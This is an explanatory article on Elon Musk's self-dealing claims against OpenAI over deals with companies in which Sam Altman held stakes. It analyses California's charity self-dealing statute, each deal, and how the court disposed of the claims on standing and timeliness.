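# Elon Musk's self-dealing claims over OpenAI's deals with companies backed by Sam Altman

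## The lawsuit and the legal meaning of self-dealing

In November 2024 Elon Musk amended his federal lawsuit against OpenAI, the artificial intelligence company he had co-founded nine years earlier. The new version alleged that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had steered business to companies in which he held personal stakes, including the chip start-up Rain AI, the discussion site Reddit, the payments firm Stripe and the fusion-power developer Helion. OpenAI began as a charity, so Musk's lawyers relied on section 5233 of the California Corporations Code, which restricts dealings between a charity and its own directors. No court has decided whether the deals broke that law. A judge dismissed the self-dealing count in March 2025 because neither Musk nor his co-plaintiff had the right to bring it. The claims that reached trial failed in May 2026 because they were filed too late.

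### OpenAI and the people in the case

The charity is OpenAI, Inc., a nonprofit corporation founded in December 2015. Musk and Altman co-chaired its first board, and its founding certificate bars any part of its income or assets from going to the private benefit of a director or officer. Musk was its largest early backer. His *Verified First Amended Complaint* (Toberoff and Parkkinen, 2024) lists payments of $44,563,500 between May 2016 and September 2020. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers described donations of more than $44 million as undisputed in her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). Musk left the board on February 21, 2018, but kept giving for another two and a half years. He started xAI in March 2023, so he was a competitor as well as a former donor when he sued.

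By 2024 most of OpenAI's activity took place in for-profit companies beneath the nonprofit. Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, launched the main one in 2019 as a "capped-profit" partnership, which limits investors' returns to a fixed multiple of what they put in. It later became OpenAI OpCo, LLC. Microsoft was one of two members of a sister company, OpenAI Global, LLC. Toberoff and Parkkinen give the plaintiffs' view that this network was a device for looting the charity, but the revenue figures they cite do show how lopsided the group had become. The nonprofit reported $44,485 on its 2022 tax return, while OpenAI as a whole reportedly took in $1.6 billion a year later.

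Altman was chief executive and sat on the nonprofit's board. The board removed him from both positions on November 17, 2023. He was chief executive again within days, and a director again by the time Musk's lawyers filed the amended complaint. His board seat is what matters under section 5233, which covers the financial interests of directors, not of executives as such. Brockman was also a director until the November 2023 upheaval.

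### The amended complaint

Musk sued first in a California state court and then in a federal one (Fortune, 2025). The federal case began on August 5, 2024. The amended complaint, which his lawyers filed on November 14, had 26 claims in 107 pages, up from 15 claims in 83, according to Insurance Journal. xAI and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI adviser who sat on the company's board from 2019 to 2023, joined as plaintiffs. The new defendants included Microsoft and California Attorney General Rob Bonta. OpenAI called the filing Musk's "third attempt in less than a year to reframe his claims" and said it was even more baseless than the earlier ones.

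Self-dealing is a small part of the complaint. The factual allegations are in paragraphs 135 to 145, and the legal claim, Count XXIII, is in paragraphs 454 to 470. Musk and Zilis brought the count against Altman and Brockman as a derivative suit, in which an individual asserts a right that belongs to an organisation. Any money recovered would have gone to OpenAI, Inc., not to Musk and Zilis.

The count first challenges the creation of OpenAI's own for-profit companies, in which the plaintiffs believed Altman and Brockman held interests. It then challenges the outside deals. The claim over the Stripe contract is also against both men, while the claims over deals with Reddit, Rain AI, Helion, two device makers and a venture with the designer Jony Ive are against Altman alone.

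The complaint is inconsistent about which OpenAI entity signed the contracts. A footnote on the first page of the complaint proper defines "OpenAI" as the nonprofit and every company under it. The factual paragraphs then allege that "OpenAI" signed various contracts, without identifying the entity. Count XXIII calls the same contracts "OpenAI, Inc.'s contracts". The statute applies only if the charity itself is a party, and the factual paragraphs do not establish that it was.

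Ten of the eleven factual paragraphs also contain the phrase "on information and belief". Lawyers use it for claims their client believes but does not know first-hand, often because the other side holds the proof. This is an ordinary and permitted way to start a lawsuit, but it means that those paragraphs rest on inference or press reports and that the evidence has yet to come. Toberoff and Parkkinen say they use the phrase so often because OpenAI's corporate entities mostly do not have to publish their affairs, so the full extent of any conflicted dealing is unknown.

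That reason is fair for the claim about the size of Altman's holdings. It is weaker for the allegation, also made on information and belief, that Altman and Brockman never went through the approval steps that would have made the deals lawful. Zilis was on the board for four of the years in question and might have been expected to know what it had voted on. The lawyers answer that the two men concealed their activities and dominated the board.

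The plaintiffs asked for a good deal:

- the return of the defendants' gains, through a constructive trust (a court order treating someone as holding property for its rightful owner)
- an accounting, compensatory damages and punitive damages
- injunctions
- the voiding of all contracts "with any Defendant(s)" that were contrary to the nonprofit's charitable purposes

That last request would have applied only to the nonprofit's contracts with defendants, which included Microsoft and OpenAI's for-profit companies but not Reddit, Stripe, Rain AI or Helion.

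### What section 5233 forbids

California's *Corporations Code Section 5231-5239* covers the duties of charity directors and defines self-dealing. A transaction is self-dealing if the charity is a party to it, at least one of the charity's directors has a "material financial interest" in it, and it doesn't qualify for any of the safe harbours, which are sets of conditions that make such a deal acceptable. The definition sets no percentage or dollar figure for "material", so a court has to judge whether the director's stake was large enough to matter.

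Subdivision (b) takes three kinds of transaction out of the section altogether:

- the board's decision on what to pay a director for serving as a director or officer
- a benefit that reaches directors or their families through a charitable programme, because they belong to the group it serves, provided the charity approved it in good faith and without unjustified favouritism
- a transaction the interested director does not actually know about, if it is worth no more than $100,000 or 1 percent of the charity's gross receipts for the previous year, whichever is less

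Toberoff and Parkkinen dispose of these exclusions in one sentence, asserting that none applies.

The right to sue belongs first to the Attorney General. Under subdivision (c), others may also sue if they join the Attorney General to the case: the charity itself, a member suing in its name, a director, an officer, or a person granted "relator status", which is the Attorney General's permission to bring a claim that normally belongs to the state. Musk and Zilis asked for that permission, and OpenAI told the court in its *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025) that the Attorney General had refused it in April 2025. The Attorney General has ten years to sue, while a private plaintiff has three years from the transaction, or two years from the date someone files written notice of it with the Attorney General.

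The safe harbours in subdivision (d) do most of the work. One is simple: the Attorney General, or a court in a case to which the Attorney General is a party, approves the transaction, before or after it happens. The one that a functioning board would normally use has four conditions, and all of them must hold:

1. The charity entered the transaction for its own benefit.
2. The terms were fair and reasonable to the charity at the time.
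3. Before the deal went through, a majority of the directors then in office approved it in good faith, knowing the material facts about the deal and about the director's interest. The interested director's vote does not count.
4. Either the board investigated reasonably and concluded in good faith that no better arrangement was available with reasonable effort, or none was in fact available.

The last safe harbour applies when it was not reasonably practicable to get the full board's approval beforehand. A committee or an authorised person may then approve the deal by the same standards, but the board must ratify it at its next meeting.

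If a transaction meets the definition and no safe harbour protects it, a court may order the interested director to hand over profits, pay for the use of the charity's property, or return what the charity lost. It can add punitive damages for fraud or malice. The list of remedies in subdivision (h) is not exhaustive, but it includes only things the director must do. It does not include cancelling a contract with an outside company, so the section is a poor fit for that part of what Musk wanted.

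It is unclear whether California's section 5233 applies to the directors of OpenAI, Inc., a Delaware corporation with its headquarters in California. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Musk and Zilis did not meet the section's rule on who may sue, but it did not discuss whether the section applies to directors of a Delaware charity.

### Conflicts, disloyalty and private inurement

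Conflicts of interest and self-dealing are different, though people often use the terms as if they were the same accusation. A conflict exists whenever a private interest could influence a decision made for an organisation, whether or not it does. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Duty of Loyalty*, a guide for directors of California charities, describes such conflicts as "neither unusual nor generally prohibited" and says that a transaction with a conflicted director may be in the charity's best interest. If a director owns shares in a power company, for example, a conflict arises as soon as the charity starts shopping for electricity. Self-dealing occurs only if the charity signs a contract with that company and the deal does not meet the conditions of a safe harbour.

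California Corporations Code section 5234 sets a separate, lighter test for contracts between organisations that merely share a director. Section 5233 takes precedence where it applies.

The duty of loyalty is broader than the rule on self-dealing. It requires directors to put the charity's interests ahead of their own, and the nonprofit law firm Adler & Colvin places both this duty and the duty of care in section 5231. A director can breach the duty of loyalty without a contract, for instance by hiding outside holdings from the rest of the board. Musk's lawyers made an allegation of that kind against Altman and pleaded breach of fiduciary duty separately, as Count XXII.

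The two rules also treat honest mistakes differently. Section 5231 generally protects a director from liability if the director acts in good faith, with reasonable care, and in what the director believes to be the charity's best interests. But that protection expressly excludes self-dealing under section 5233, so a director can sincerely believe that a deal is good for the charity and still be liable. Good faith then affects what the court orders the director to pay.

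Federal tax law prohibits private inurement, meaning that a charity with tax-exempt status under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code may not let its earnings flow to insiders. A charity that breaks this rule risks losing its exemption. The Internal Revenue Service enforces the rule, while the Attorney General and the charity's own people can enforce section 5233 in court. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Nonprofit Board Member Conflicts of Interest* says a charity's conflict policy should cover state self-dealing law and the federal tax rules separately.

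Either violation can occur without the other. If a board votes its chief executive a grossly inflated salary, that may be inurement, but section 5233 does not apply because it excludes pay. If a charity buys something from a director's company at a fair price but without a board vote, that is self-dealing under the statute, even though there may be no inurement.

### A worked example

Suppose a charity with seven directors wants to buy laboratory equipment for $10 million from a supplier that is 20 percent owned by one of the directors. The director tells the board about the stake, and the staff get quotes of $10.3 million and $10.8 million from two rival suppliers. The board then approves the purchase by four votes to two, with the interested director abstaining, and the charity signs. The purchase is lawful. The director still has a conflict of interest, but the transaction meets the four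 conditions, so it is not self-dealing. Four votes is the minimum because approval requires a majority of all seven directors in office. The interested director may stay in the room and count towards the quorum.

If the director does not disclose the stake, and the other six unanimously approve the purchase at the same price with all other facts unchanged, their vote no longer protects the deal because they didn't know about their colleague's interest. The deal is self-dealing unless the Attorney General or a court approves it, even though the charity did not overpay. If the supplier made $1 million on the sale, the director's share is $200,000, and a court could order the director to pay that amount to the charity.

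A vague mention of "some shares" would probably not be enough either. The California Attorney General's regulations for charities that report such transactions to the state, *Notices and Requests to the Attorney General*, give an idea of which facts are material: the price, the estimated market value, the alternatives the board considered, and what the interested person disclosed. The regulations govern filings with the Attorney General, not board votes, but a board without this information would struggle to show that it knew what it was approving.

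In another version of this example, the board knows about the stake and approves the purchase, but a rival would have sold the same equipment for $8 million. The deal is unlawful despite the board's informed approval because its terms are unfair to the charity. The obvious measure of damages is the $2 million difference.

When the gap is smaller, the result depends on whether the board looked for a better offer. Suppose the rival would have charged $9.8 million, so that $10 million was still within the range of fair prices. If the board investigated reasonably and honestly concluded that it could not do better, the safe harbour protects the deal even though the conclusion was wrong. If nobody checked, and a phone call would have turned up the cheaper offer, the safe harbour does not apply.

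In the final variation, the price is fair and all seven directors know about the stake, but the chief executive signs the contract without bringing it to the board. This is also self-dealing, because the directors' general awareness does not count as approval. A committee vote would fix it only in the urgent case described above. The charity could still ask the Attorney General to approve the purchase afterwards.

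For OpenAI, the most important detail is which entity signs the contract. Suppose a director hides a financial stake in a deal, the price is inflated and nobody votes, but a for-profit subsidiary signs the contract instead of the charity. On the plain words of section 5233, the charity is not a party, so a plaintiff would first have to persuade a court to treat the subsidiary's contract as the charity's own.

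## The deals tested against the definition

In its April 2025 response to the complaint, OpenAI (2025) answered each paragraph about the deals with Rain AI, Stripe and Helion with only the word "Denied". These denials are hard to use as evidence because each paragraph contains several claims, and OpenAI could deny the paragraph if any one of them was wrong. In the Rain AI paragraph, for example, Musk's lawyers alleged that Altman caused the deal, that it was worth $51 million and that he held a significant interest in the company.

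The trial in May 2026 produced better evidence. Musk's lead trial lawyer, Steven Molo, showed the court a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI, and the holdings' market value at the end of 2025. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) puts the total at more than $2 billion, including $1.7 billion in Helion and $633 million in Stripe. Altman also testified about who had negotiated and approved the Helion and Reddit deals.

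### Rain AI

Rain AI was developing neuromorphic chips, which imitate how the brain processes information. The complaint's factual section has one sentence on the company, alleging that Altman caused OpenAI to sign the $51 million deal in 2019.

The public evidence goes back to a Wired report from late 2023. According to DatacenterDynamics, OpenAI signed a letter of intent to spend $51 million on Rain's chips once they were available. DailyAI (2023) describes the agreement as nonbinding. Rain had not shipped any chips by then and was telling investors that the first might go out the following October. There is no public evidence that OpenAI ever bought any of the chips, and Rain AI is not among the companies that Reuters named from the trial list. Calling the agreement "a $51 million AI chip deal" therefore overstates what is known.

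Altman had personally invested more than $1 million in Rain. It is not known who negotiated the letter for OpenAI or whether the board voted on it.

The letter was still useful to Rain. The Decoder reports that documents for a $33 million funding round in April 2022 gave Altman's personal investment and OpenAI's letter of intent as the two reasons to back the company. If the letter helped Rain raise money at a higher valuation, Altman's shares may have gained value without OpenAI spending anything. That is a stronger argument than the one in the complaint, although it is hard to say what the nonprofit lost.

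### Reddit

Musk's lawyers allege that Altman induced OpenAI to license Reddit's content in May 2024, when he and entities he controlled owned 7.6 percent of Reddit. Reddit's shares then rose 10 percent, which the lawyers say added $69 million to the value of his stake.

The claimed figures are consistent with each other. If a 10 percent rise added $69 million to the value of Altman's stake, the stake was worth about $690 million beforehand. If that stake was 7.6 percent of Reddit, the whole company was worth about $9.1 billion. Reuters reports that Altman's holdings were worth more than $600 million on the day Reddit went public in 2024, which is in the same range as the $690 million. OpenAI denied the 7.6 percent figure without giving another one. It said it didn't know enough to admit or deny the share-price claims, although Reddit's share price is public.

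The $69 million was a paper gain, not a payment from OpenAI. It arose because investors were willing to pay more for Reddit's shares, and Altman could keep it only by selling at the higher price. Toberoff and Parkkinen do not say what OpenAI paid for the licence. Altman owned 7.6 percent of Reddit, so even if Reddit had no costs, OpenAI would have had to pay more than $900 million for his indirect share of the fee to reach $69 million. The lawyers also attribute Reddit's first profit as a public company "in large part" to the OpenAI licence, but they give no figures for that either.

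They then contrast Reddit with The New York Times and the Chicago Tribune. OpenAI admits that Altman had no stake in either newspaper and that it made no deal with them. This doesn't show favouritism, because a publisher that refused OpenAI's offer, or preferred to sue, would also have no deal. The comparison also omits publishers that had signed licences before Reddit did, such as the Associated Press and the Financial Times. A better test would be whether OpenAI paid Reddit more than it paid other publishers for content of similar value.

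When OpenAI announced the Reddit deal, it disclosed that Altman was a shareholder. It said its chief operating officer had led the partnership and its independent board had approved it. At trial, Molo said Altman had an "obvious conflict" in leading the negotiations. Altman replied that the board was to approve any final terms and that "I had other people in the room with me." He called this "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal."

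That reply suggests Altman took part in at least some of the talks, which a recused director usually wouldn't do. But section 5233 doesn't require an interested director to stay out of negotiations. The more important questions are whether the other directors voted before OpenAI signed and whether they knew the size of his stake. The board's minutes would be better evidence on both than Altman's description of the process.

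Altman had sold his Reddit stake by the end of 2025.

### Stripe

The complaint alleges that by March 15, 2023, OpenAI had chosen Stripe to process its customers' payments, and that Altman and Brockman both owned significant stakes in Stripe. OpenAI denied this, but the trial evidence supports much of it. Stripe was on the list of companies that had done business with OpenAI. Altman's stake was worth $633 million, and Shopifreaks' *Musk v. Altman trial continues with shocking testimony* puts Brockman's at $471 million.

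These values are recent, so they do not establish what either man owned in March 2023. But Brockman worked at Stripe before he co-founded OpenAI, so his interest may well be old.

A payment processor normally keeps a small fee from each sale, so Stripe's gain would depend on OpenAI's sales and the agreed fee rate, which is not public. Stripe is a common choice for online businesses, so OpenAI might have chosen it on the same terms even if neither man had owned a share. That would help show that the price was fair, but a fair price is not enough without the board's approval.

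There is no public account of who negotiated the contract or whether the board approved it. The board could have approved it without the votes of Altman and Brockman. Toberoff and Parkkinen list nine directors for 2022, so a majority was five, and there were seven other directors. One of the seven was Zilis, Musk's co-plaintiff.

### Helion

Altman has the most money at stake in Helion, which is trying to build the world's first fusion power plant. Fortune (2026) reports that he became its chairman and a major backer in 2015, shortly before he co-founded OpenAI. The size of his stake was uncertain for years. The Next Web's *OpenAI is in talks to buy fusion energy from Helion* cites earlier reports of about $375 million, while the trial list put it at $1.7 billion. Analytics Drift says Altman owns about a third of the company, which is consistent with the trial figure, since $1.7 billion is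 31 percent of Helion's $5.4 billion valuation by investors in January 2025.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI was "hammering out" a deal to buy large amounts of electricity from Helion. It also alleges that Microsoft, "Altman's ally", enriched him by signing its own power agreement with Helion in May 2023. The Microsoft agreement cannot be self-dealing under section 5233, because neither the nonprofit nor any other OpenAI company bought anything.

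OpenAI denied both allegations in April 2025. Altman's testimony a year later makes the first denial look rather narrow. He said he had asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion, and had vouched for it as a good deal. In 2024, the two companies first signed an agreement to secure future energy for OpenAI. They may have already signed it when Musk's lawyers filed the amended complaint in November, in which case OpenAI was no longer "hammering out" anything. But OpenAI did not indicate in its answer that an agreement existed.

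Altman testified that someone else had signed for OpenAI and that he had been "recused from it on both sides". That is a more complete withdrawal than he described for Reddit. But the recusal covered the 2024 negotiations, and it began after Altman, who was both Helion's chairman and OpenAI's chief executive, had recommended Helion to OpenAI's board as a good deal.

Besides Altman, two other directors may have had an interest in Helion at that earlier stage. Fortune names Reid Hoffman, who was on OpenAI's board until about March 2023, as a key Helion investor. Mathur (2026), in *Nuclear startup Helion hits $15.5 billion valuation in latest funding round*, names Brockman as another backer. If both had invested by late 2022, three of the nine directors had money in Helion. Hoffman and Brockman had left the board by the time OpenAI signed.

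Altman left Helion's board in March 2026 because Helion and OpenAI were discussing a larger deal. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman exits Helion Energy's board as firms explore partnership* (Lamba, 2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI would get an initial 12.5 percent of Helion's production, equivalent to 5 gigawatts by 2030 and 50 gigawatts by 2035. For comparison, the fusion plant Helion agreed to develop for the steelmaker Nucor is half a gigawatt. A Helion spokesperson said the company had made no new customer announcements beyond Microsoft and Nucor, which suggests that it had never announced its 2024 agreement with OpenAI.

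Altman still had a conflict of interest after giving up the board seat. In a post quoted in Outlook Business' *Sam Altman Steps Down from Helion Energy Board*, he said he would still have a financial interest and would "still be recused from negotiations".

The larger deal does not appear to have been signed, but Altman's financial interest in it has grown. Mathur reports that a funding round in June 2026 valued Helion at $15.5 billion. If Altman kept all his shares and bought no more, his stake would now be worth roughly $4.7 billion. Stenlund (2026), in *USA går in med miljarder i Sam Altmans kärnfusionsbolag*, reports that Altman was still a part-owner in October 2026, when the US government was planning to invest $175 million.

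Helion has no revenue, so its value depends on whether investors believe it will have electricity to sell and customers to buy it. A commitment from OpenAI would help persuade them that the customers exist, but the electricity is in some doubt. Helion agreed to supply Microsoft by 2028, yet Neuhauser (2026) reports in *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy* that it is now hedging on how soon it expects to sell fusion power. It is difficult to judge whether any price OpenAI agreed to was fair, because there is no working fusion supplier to compare it with.

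### The smaller ventures and OpenAI's own companies

Humane and Limitless are device makers that planned to run their products on OpenAI's software, an arrangement in which the device maker would normally pay OpenAI. OpenAI admitted that Altman had invested in both companies but denied the rest, including that his holding companies owned 15 percent of Humane. Selling to a director's company can also be self-dealing, for instance if the charity charges too little, but the complaint's paragraphs on these companies do not allege a discount. The allegation about Jony Ive, Apple's former design chief, concerned only plans for a device company. OpenAI used its own stock to buy Ive's start-up, io, in 2025, after the amended complaint. That purchase would raise a self-dealing question only if Altman had a stake in io.

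The OpenAI Startup Fund invests in young AI companies. Musk's lawyers say it raised $175 million, that Altman controls it and that he stands to profit from it. Altman had been the fund's legal owner, but OpenAI transferred control to Ian Hathaway, who ran its investments, in spring 2024, so the claim that Altman controlled it was out of date by November 2024. OpenAI described the original arrangement as temporary and denied that Altman had any financial interest in the fund. None of these four ventures, as Musk's lawyers pleaded them, involved a payment by OpenAI.

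The self-dealing count also covered Altman's and Brockman's alleged interests in OpenAI's own for-profit companies. Brockman testified that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had invested none of his own money, according to Newsday (2026). That is about 3.5 percent of OpenAI at its $852 billion valuation. Reuters reports that Altman holds no direct equity. If Brockman received his stake as pay, whether it counts as self-dealing may depend partly on section 5233's exclusion for directors' pay.

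### Which parts of the definition are met

| Deal | Nonprofit a party? | Material financial interest? | Fair terms? | Informed board approval? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rain AI | Unknown | Disputed | Unknown; no known purchase | Unknown |
| Reddit | Unknown | Very likely | Unknown | OpenAI says the board approved; details unknown |
| Stripe | Unknown, probably not | Likely for both men | Unknown | Unknown |
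| Helion (2024) | Unknown | Very likely | Unknown | Altman says he was recused; any vote unknown |

The first column is the biggest problem for Musk. OpenAI's court filing is no clearer than his about who signed which deal, because its counterclaims use "OpenAI" for the nonprofit and two of its companies together. Musk's own theory also weakens his case on this point. Toberoff and Parkkinen allege that Altman and Brockman moved most of the nonprofit's staff and intellectual property into the for-profit companies. If so, the nonprofit had little reason to license training data or hire a payment processor, and one of the companies beneath it probably signed those deals.

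This is clearest for Stripe, because the payments came from OpenAI's customers and the nonprofit had reported almost no revenue. The Rain AI letter is harder to classify because it dates from 2019, when OpenAI launched its main for-profit company and, as OpenAI admits, the nonprofit contributed assets to it.

The interested person must also have been a director. Altman left the board in November 2023 and rejoined in March 2024, so he was a director when OpenAI signed with Reddit that May. The Helion agreement also dates from 2024, but the month is not public. If the companies signed it before Altman rejoined the board, this part of the definition is harder to meet.

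Altman's interest is most clearly material for Helion and Reddit, where his stakes were worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Stripe is a little less certain, because one customer's fees may not matter much to someone with a large stake in a large company. Rain AI is the most open to dispute. An investment of just over $1 million might not sway someone as rich as Altman, but a $51 million order could matter a great deal to a start-up with nothing yet to sell. At trial, Molo questioned Altman about an even more lopsided case, a $10 billion computing deal between OpenAI and the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman held a stake worth $3.2 million.

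Musk's lawyers argue that the board could not have validly approved the deals, because people aligned with Altman and Brockman dominated it. They count only three of the nine directors in 2022 as truly independent: Zilis, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. But much of the complaint's case against the other six is that they had ties to the technology industry, which section 5233 does not bar. It requires the approving directors to act in good faith and know the material facts. The allegation that Altman lied to the board about his outside holdings is more serious, because if he did, the directors' approval was not informed, even if they were independent.

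## Who may sue, and how the court disposed of the claims

Judge Gonzalez Rogers considered only whether Musk and Zilis had standing, the legal right to bring this claim, so she did not reach the questions of who signed the Stripe contract or what OpenAI paid Reddit.

### Why so few people can sue for a charity

When a director's side deal costs an ordinary company money, its shareholders lose money too, and they can sue on the company's behalf. A charity has no shareholders. It exists for the public, and OpenAI's intended beneficiary is all of humanity, so letting every beneficiary sue would let anyone sue. The charity would have to spend donations on lawyers, and a competitor could use a lawsuit to see its contracts.

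California leaves most enforcement against self-dealing at charities to the Attorney General. Apart from the Attorney General and people with a current role in the charity, only relators can sue under section 5233. Relators run a case in the state's name and under its supervision.

The drawback is that a director who falls out with the chief executive often leaves the board and then loses the right to sue. Musk's case supports both sides of the argument, because Zilis, as a former director, might have known things that no outsider could, but Musk owned a competing AI company.

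### The plaintiffs' argument for standing

Musk and Zilis were not directors or officers of the nonprofit when they sued, so they relied on section 5710 of the Corporations Code, which governs derivative suits by a charity's members. It requires a plaintiff to have been a member during at least part of the transaction, and either to have asked the board to act or to explain why they did not ask.

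In nonprofit law, a member is broadly someone whom the charity's own rules entitle to vote for its directors. Musk and Zilis treated their time on the board as membership. Even if that was right, both had left the board before suing. Musk left more than six years before he filed the federal case, and Zilis left 20 months before she joined it. In *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, Musk and Zilis (2024) argued that past membership was enough, citing *Turner v. Victoria*, a 2023 California Supreme Court decision. But the director in that case had sued while still in office and then lost her seat. The court let her continue, but it did not hold that a former director could start a new case.

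The plaintiffs also argued that asking the board to sue Altman would have been pointless because his allies dominated it. Courts excuse a plaintiff from asking in such cases, but this meets only one of section 5710's requirements. A former member would still fail the requirement to be a current member.

The plaintiffs joined Attorney General Rob Bonta to the case, as section 5233 requires. They named him as a defendant because he had not responded to their attempts to make him a plaintiff. Bonta moved to dismiss the claim against him. Joining him would not have been enough for them to sue, because a private plaintiff must also be on the statute's list of who may sue.

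The dates in the complaint narrowed the claim further. Musk claimed standing for transactions begun before February 21, 2018, and Zilis for those between March 11, 2019 and March 23, 2023. The table applies these periods and section 5233's three-year limit for private plaintiffs, measured back from November 14, 2024, when the self-dealing count first appeared.

| Deal | Date | Musk's period? | Zilis's period? | Within three years? |
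| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rain AI | 2019 | No | Probably | No |
| Stripe | By March 15, 2023 | No | Yes | Only if signed after mid-November 2021 |
| Reddit | May 2024 | No | No | Yes |
| Helion | 2024 | No | No | Yes |

Even if the judge had accepted the whole argument about former members, Musk could not have challenged any of the four deals. Zilis could probably have challenged only the Stripe deal, which is also the one the nonprofit is least likely to have signed.

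Altman testified that he had recommended Helion to OpenAI's board in late 2022, when Zilis was a director, so she could perhaps have argued that part of the transaction took place during her tenure. But he gave that testimony in 2026, more than a year after the judge had dismissed the count.

### The order of March 4, 2025

The judge first addressed self-dealing when Musk and Zilis asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case is under way. The last of the motion's four requests was to keep the nonprofit from dealing with any company in which a defendant had a "material financial interest".

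The proposed injunction was much broader than section 5233, which covers only directors' interests and allows fair, properly approved deals. Microsoft was a defendant and had a large interest in OpenAI's for-profit business, so the injunction, read literally, would have stopped the nonprofit from contracting with some of its own subsidiaries.

Gonzalez Rogers denied the request in about a page of her order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. She checked the plaintiffs against the list of people who may sue. Neither was a director or an officer, and she noted in a footnote that the Attorney General had not yet answered their request for relator status. The only remaining category was membership, and she held that they were "not currently members" and that having been members at some point was "insufficient as a matter of law".

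In footnote 13, the judge granted the pending motion to dismiss Count XXIII, the self-dealing count, because the plaintiffs had no standing. She said that she needed no further briefing.

The judge ruled narrowly. She did not decide whether OpenAI's directors had ever counted as members, whether Altman's allies controlled the board, or whether any deal met the definition of self-dealing. She also did not choose between California and Delaware law, and mentioned Delaware only when she cited OpenAI's certificates of incorporation as evidence of its charitable purposes.

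She also cited no case for the rule that a plaintiff must be a member at the time of the suit. That rule is the more natural reading of section 5233, which refers to "a member asserting the right", not a former member. But section 5710 expressly requires membership at the time of the transaction, so the plaintiffs' reading was not absurd.

The same order let Musk continue with a different claim, breach of charitable trust. He alleged that he had donated on the condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit, and that its leaders had broken that condition. Gonzalez Rogers accepted, for the purposes of the motion, that he could sue as a settlor, the person whose gift creates a trust. Older trust law generally did not let settlors sue, but she followed what she called the modern trend. Musk could sue over what happened to his donations, but not over contracts between OpenAI and Altman's companies.

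### The Attorney General's refusal

Musk's remaining way to bring the claims was as a relator, but the Attorney General's office refused him that status on April 14, 2025. MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025) quotes the letter from Caitlin Noble, a supervising deputy attorney general, who wrote that the request did not serve the overall public interest of Californians and that Musk appeared to want "the charitable assets for his own use". She added that a relator generally has no personal stake in the outcome.

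Two months earlier, a group of investors led by Musk had offered about $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets. Tong reports in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* that Musk's lawyer replied that the attorney general's office had misunderstood the bid, because Musk did not want to buy OpenAI if its nonprofit structure stayed as it was. That is a partial answer at best, because although the self-dealing count sought money for the charity and not for Musk, he had also tried to buy the charity's assets and owned one of its competitors.

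Musk's lawyers told the court that the refusal was not final and that they might challenge it in state court. In June, Noble wrote that there was "no statutory basis for reconsideration", as MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025) reports.

Noble's quoted reasons for the refusal concern Musk and the public interest, not the terms of any deal, so the refusal did not clear Altman. The Attorney General can still sue, and has until May 2034 to do so over the Reddit licence.

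### The order of May 1, 2025

Gonzalez Rogers (2025), in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, applied the March reasoning to two related derivative claims. She dismissed both Count XXII, a claim that Altman and Brockman breached their fiduciary duty to the nonprofit, and Count XXIV, a claim that Microsoft and OpenAI's for-profit companies helped them do so. She noted that she had already dismissed Count XXIII, the self-dealing claim, in March, but some accounts date that dismissal to May because her closing list of rulings includes it.

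Losing Count XXII mattered because it was the natural claim for arguing that Altman had hidden his investments from the board, regardless of which OpenAI entity had signed the contracts.

Gonzalez Rogers dismissed all three counts without leave to amend, because nothing Musk and Zilis could have added to the complaint would have made them current members. In the two racketeering counts, Musk and xAI had alleged, among other things, that the defendants ran OpenAI through a pattern of crimes to engage in self-dealing. She found that they had not shown how the defendants did this, and pointed out that developing technology and creating subsidiaries are not racketeering offences. She dismissed these counts too, but allowed Musk and xAI to amend them because better facts might have fixed these problems.

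In August 2025, after Musk had a second chance to make his racketeering claims, the judge dismissed them permanently ("with prejudice"), according to Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025).

### What reached the trial

Musk and xAI filed a second amended complaint on May 22, 2025, in which Zilis was no longer a plaintiff. The main surviving claims concerned the promises Musk said he had received when he donated. That October, OpenAI (2025) asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, on four of them: breach of charitable trust, fraud, constructive fraud and unjust enrichment. Gonzalez Rogers refused in January 2026.

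Three weeks before the trial, Musk raised self-dealing again, this time as part of the remedy. In *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies*, Musk (2026) said he would ask the judge to remove Altman from the nonprofit's board. He also wanted Altman and Brockman to hand over to the charity "all profits derived from self-dealing transactions", and would take nothing for himself.

This would have achieved much of what Count XXIII sought, but through Musk's standing as a donor. Three days later, OpenAI (2026) raised the strong objection that recovering money for the nonprofit was "of course derivative", and that the court had already ruled that Musk could not bring derivative claims. Musk's best answer was that a court enforcing a charitable trust has wide powers to repair the damage, whoever brings the case. Because of the verdict, the judge did not have to award any remedy.

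On April 24, 2026, the judge let Musk drop his fraud claims. That left two of the original 26 claims, unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*). She split the trial into liability and remedies phases and gave the jury only an advisory role.

The jury heard about Altman's outside investments when Molo questioned him about the nine companies on his list. But Count XXIII was no longer in the case, so the jurors could not find Altman liable for self-dealing under section 5233. Evidence about Reddit or Helion could only support the broader argument that he and Brockman had used a charity to enrich themselves, and that argument was mainly about OpenAI's own conversion into a profit-making business.

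### The verdict of May 18, 2026

The nine jurors took about two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Gonzalez Rogers accepted their finding the same day and dismissed the claims.

OpenAI had raised this defence a year earlier against the fraud claim, arguing that Altman told Musk about the first for-profit company in a 2019 email. In May 2025 the judge declined to dismiss the claim on that basis, because the email did not concern OpenAI, Inc. and she could not settle the point without more evidence. After the trial she said substantial evidence supported the jury's finding.

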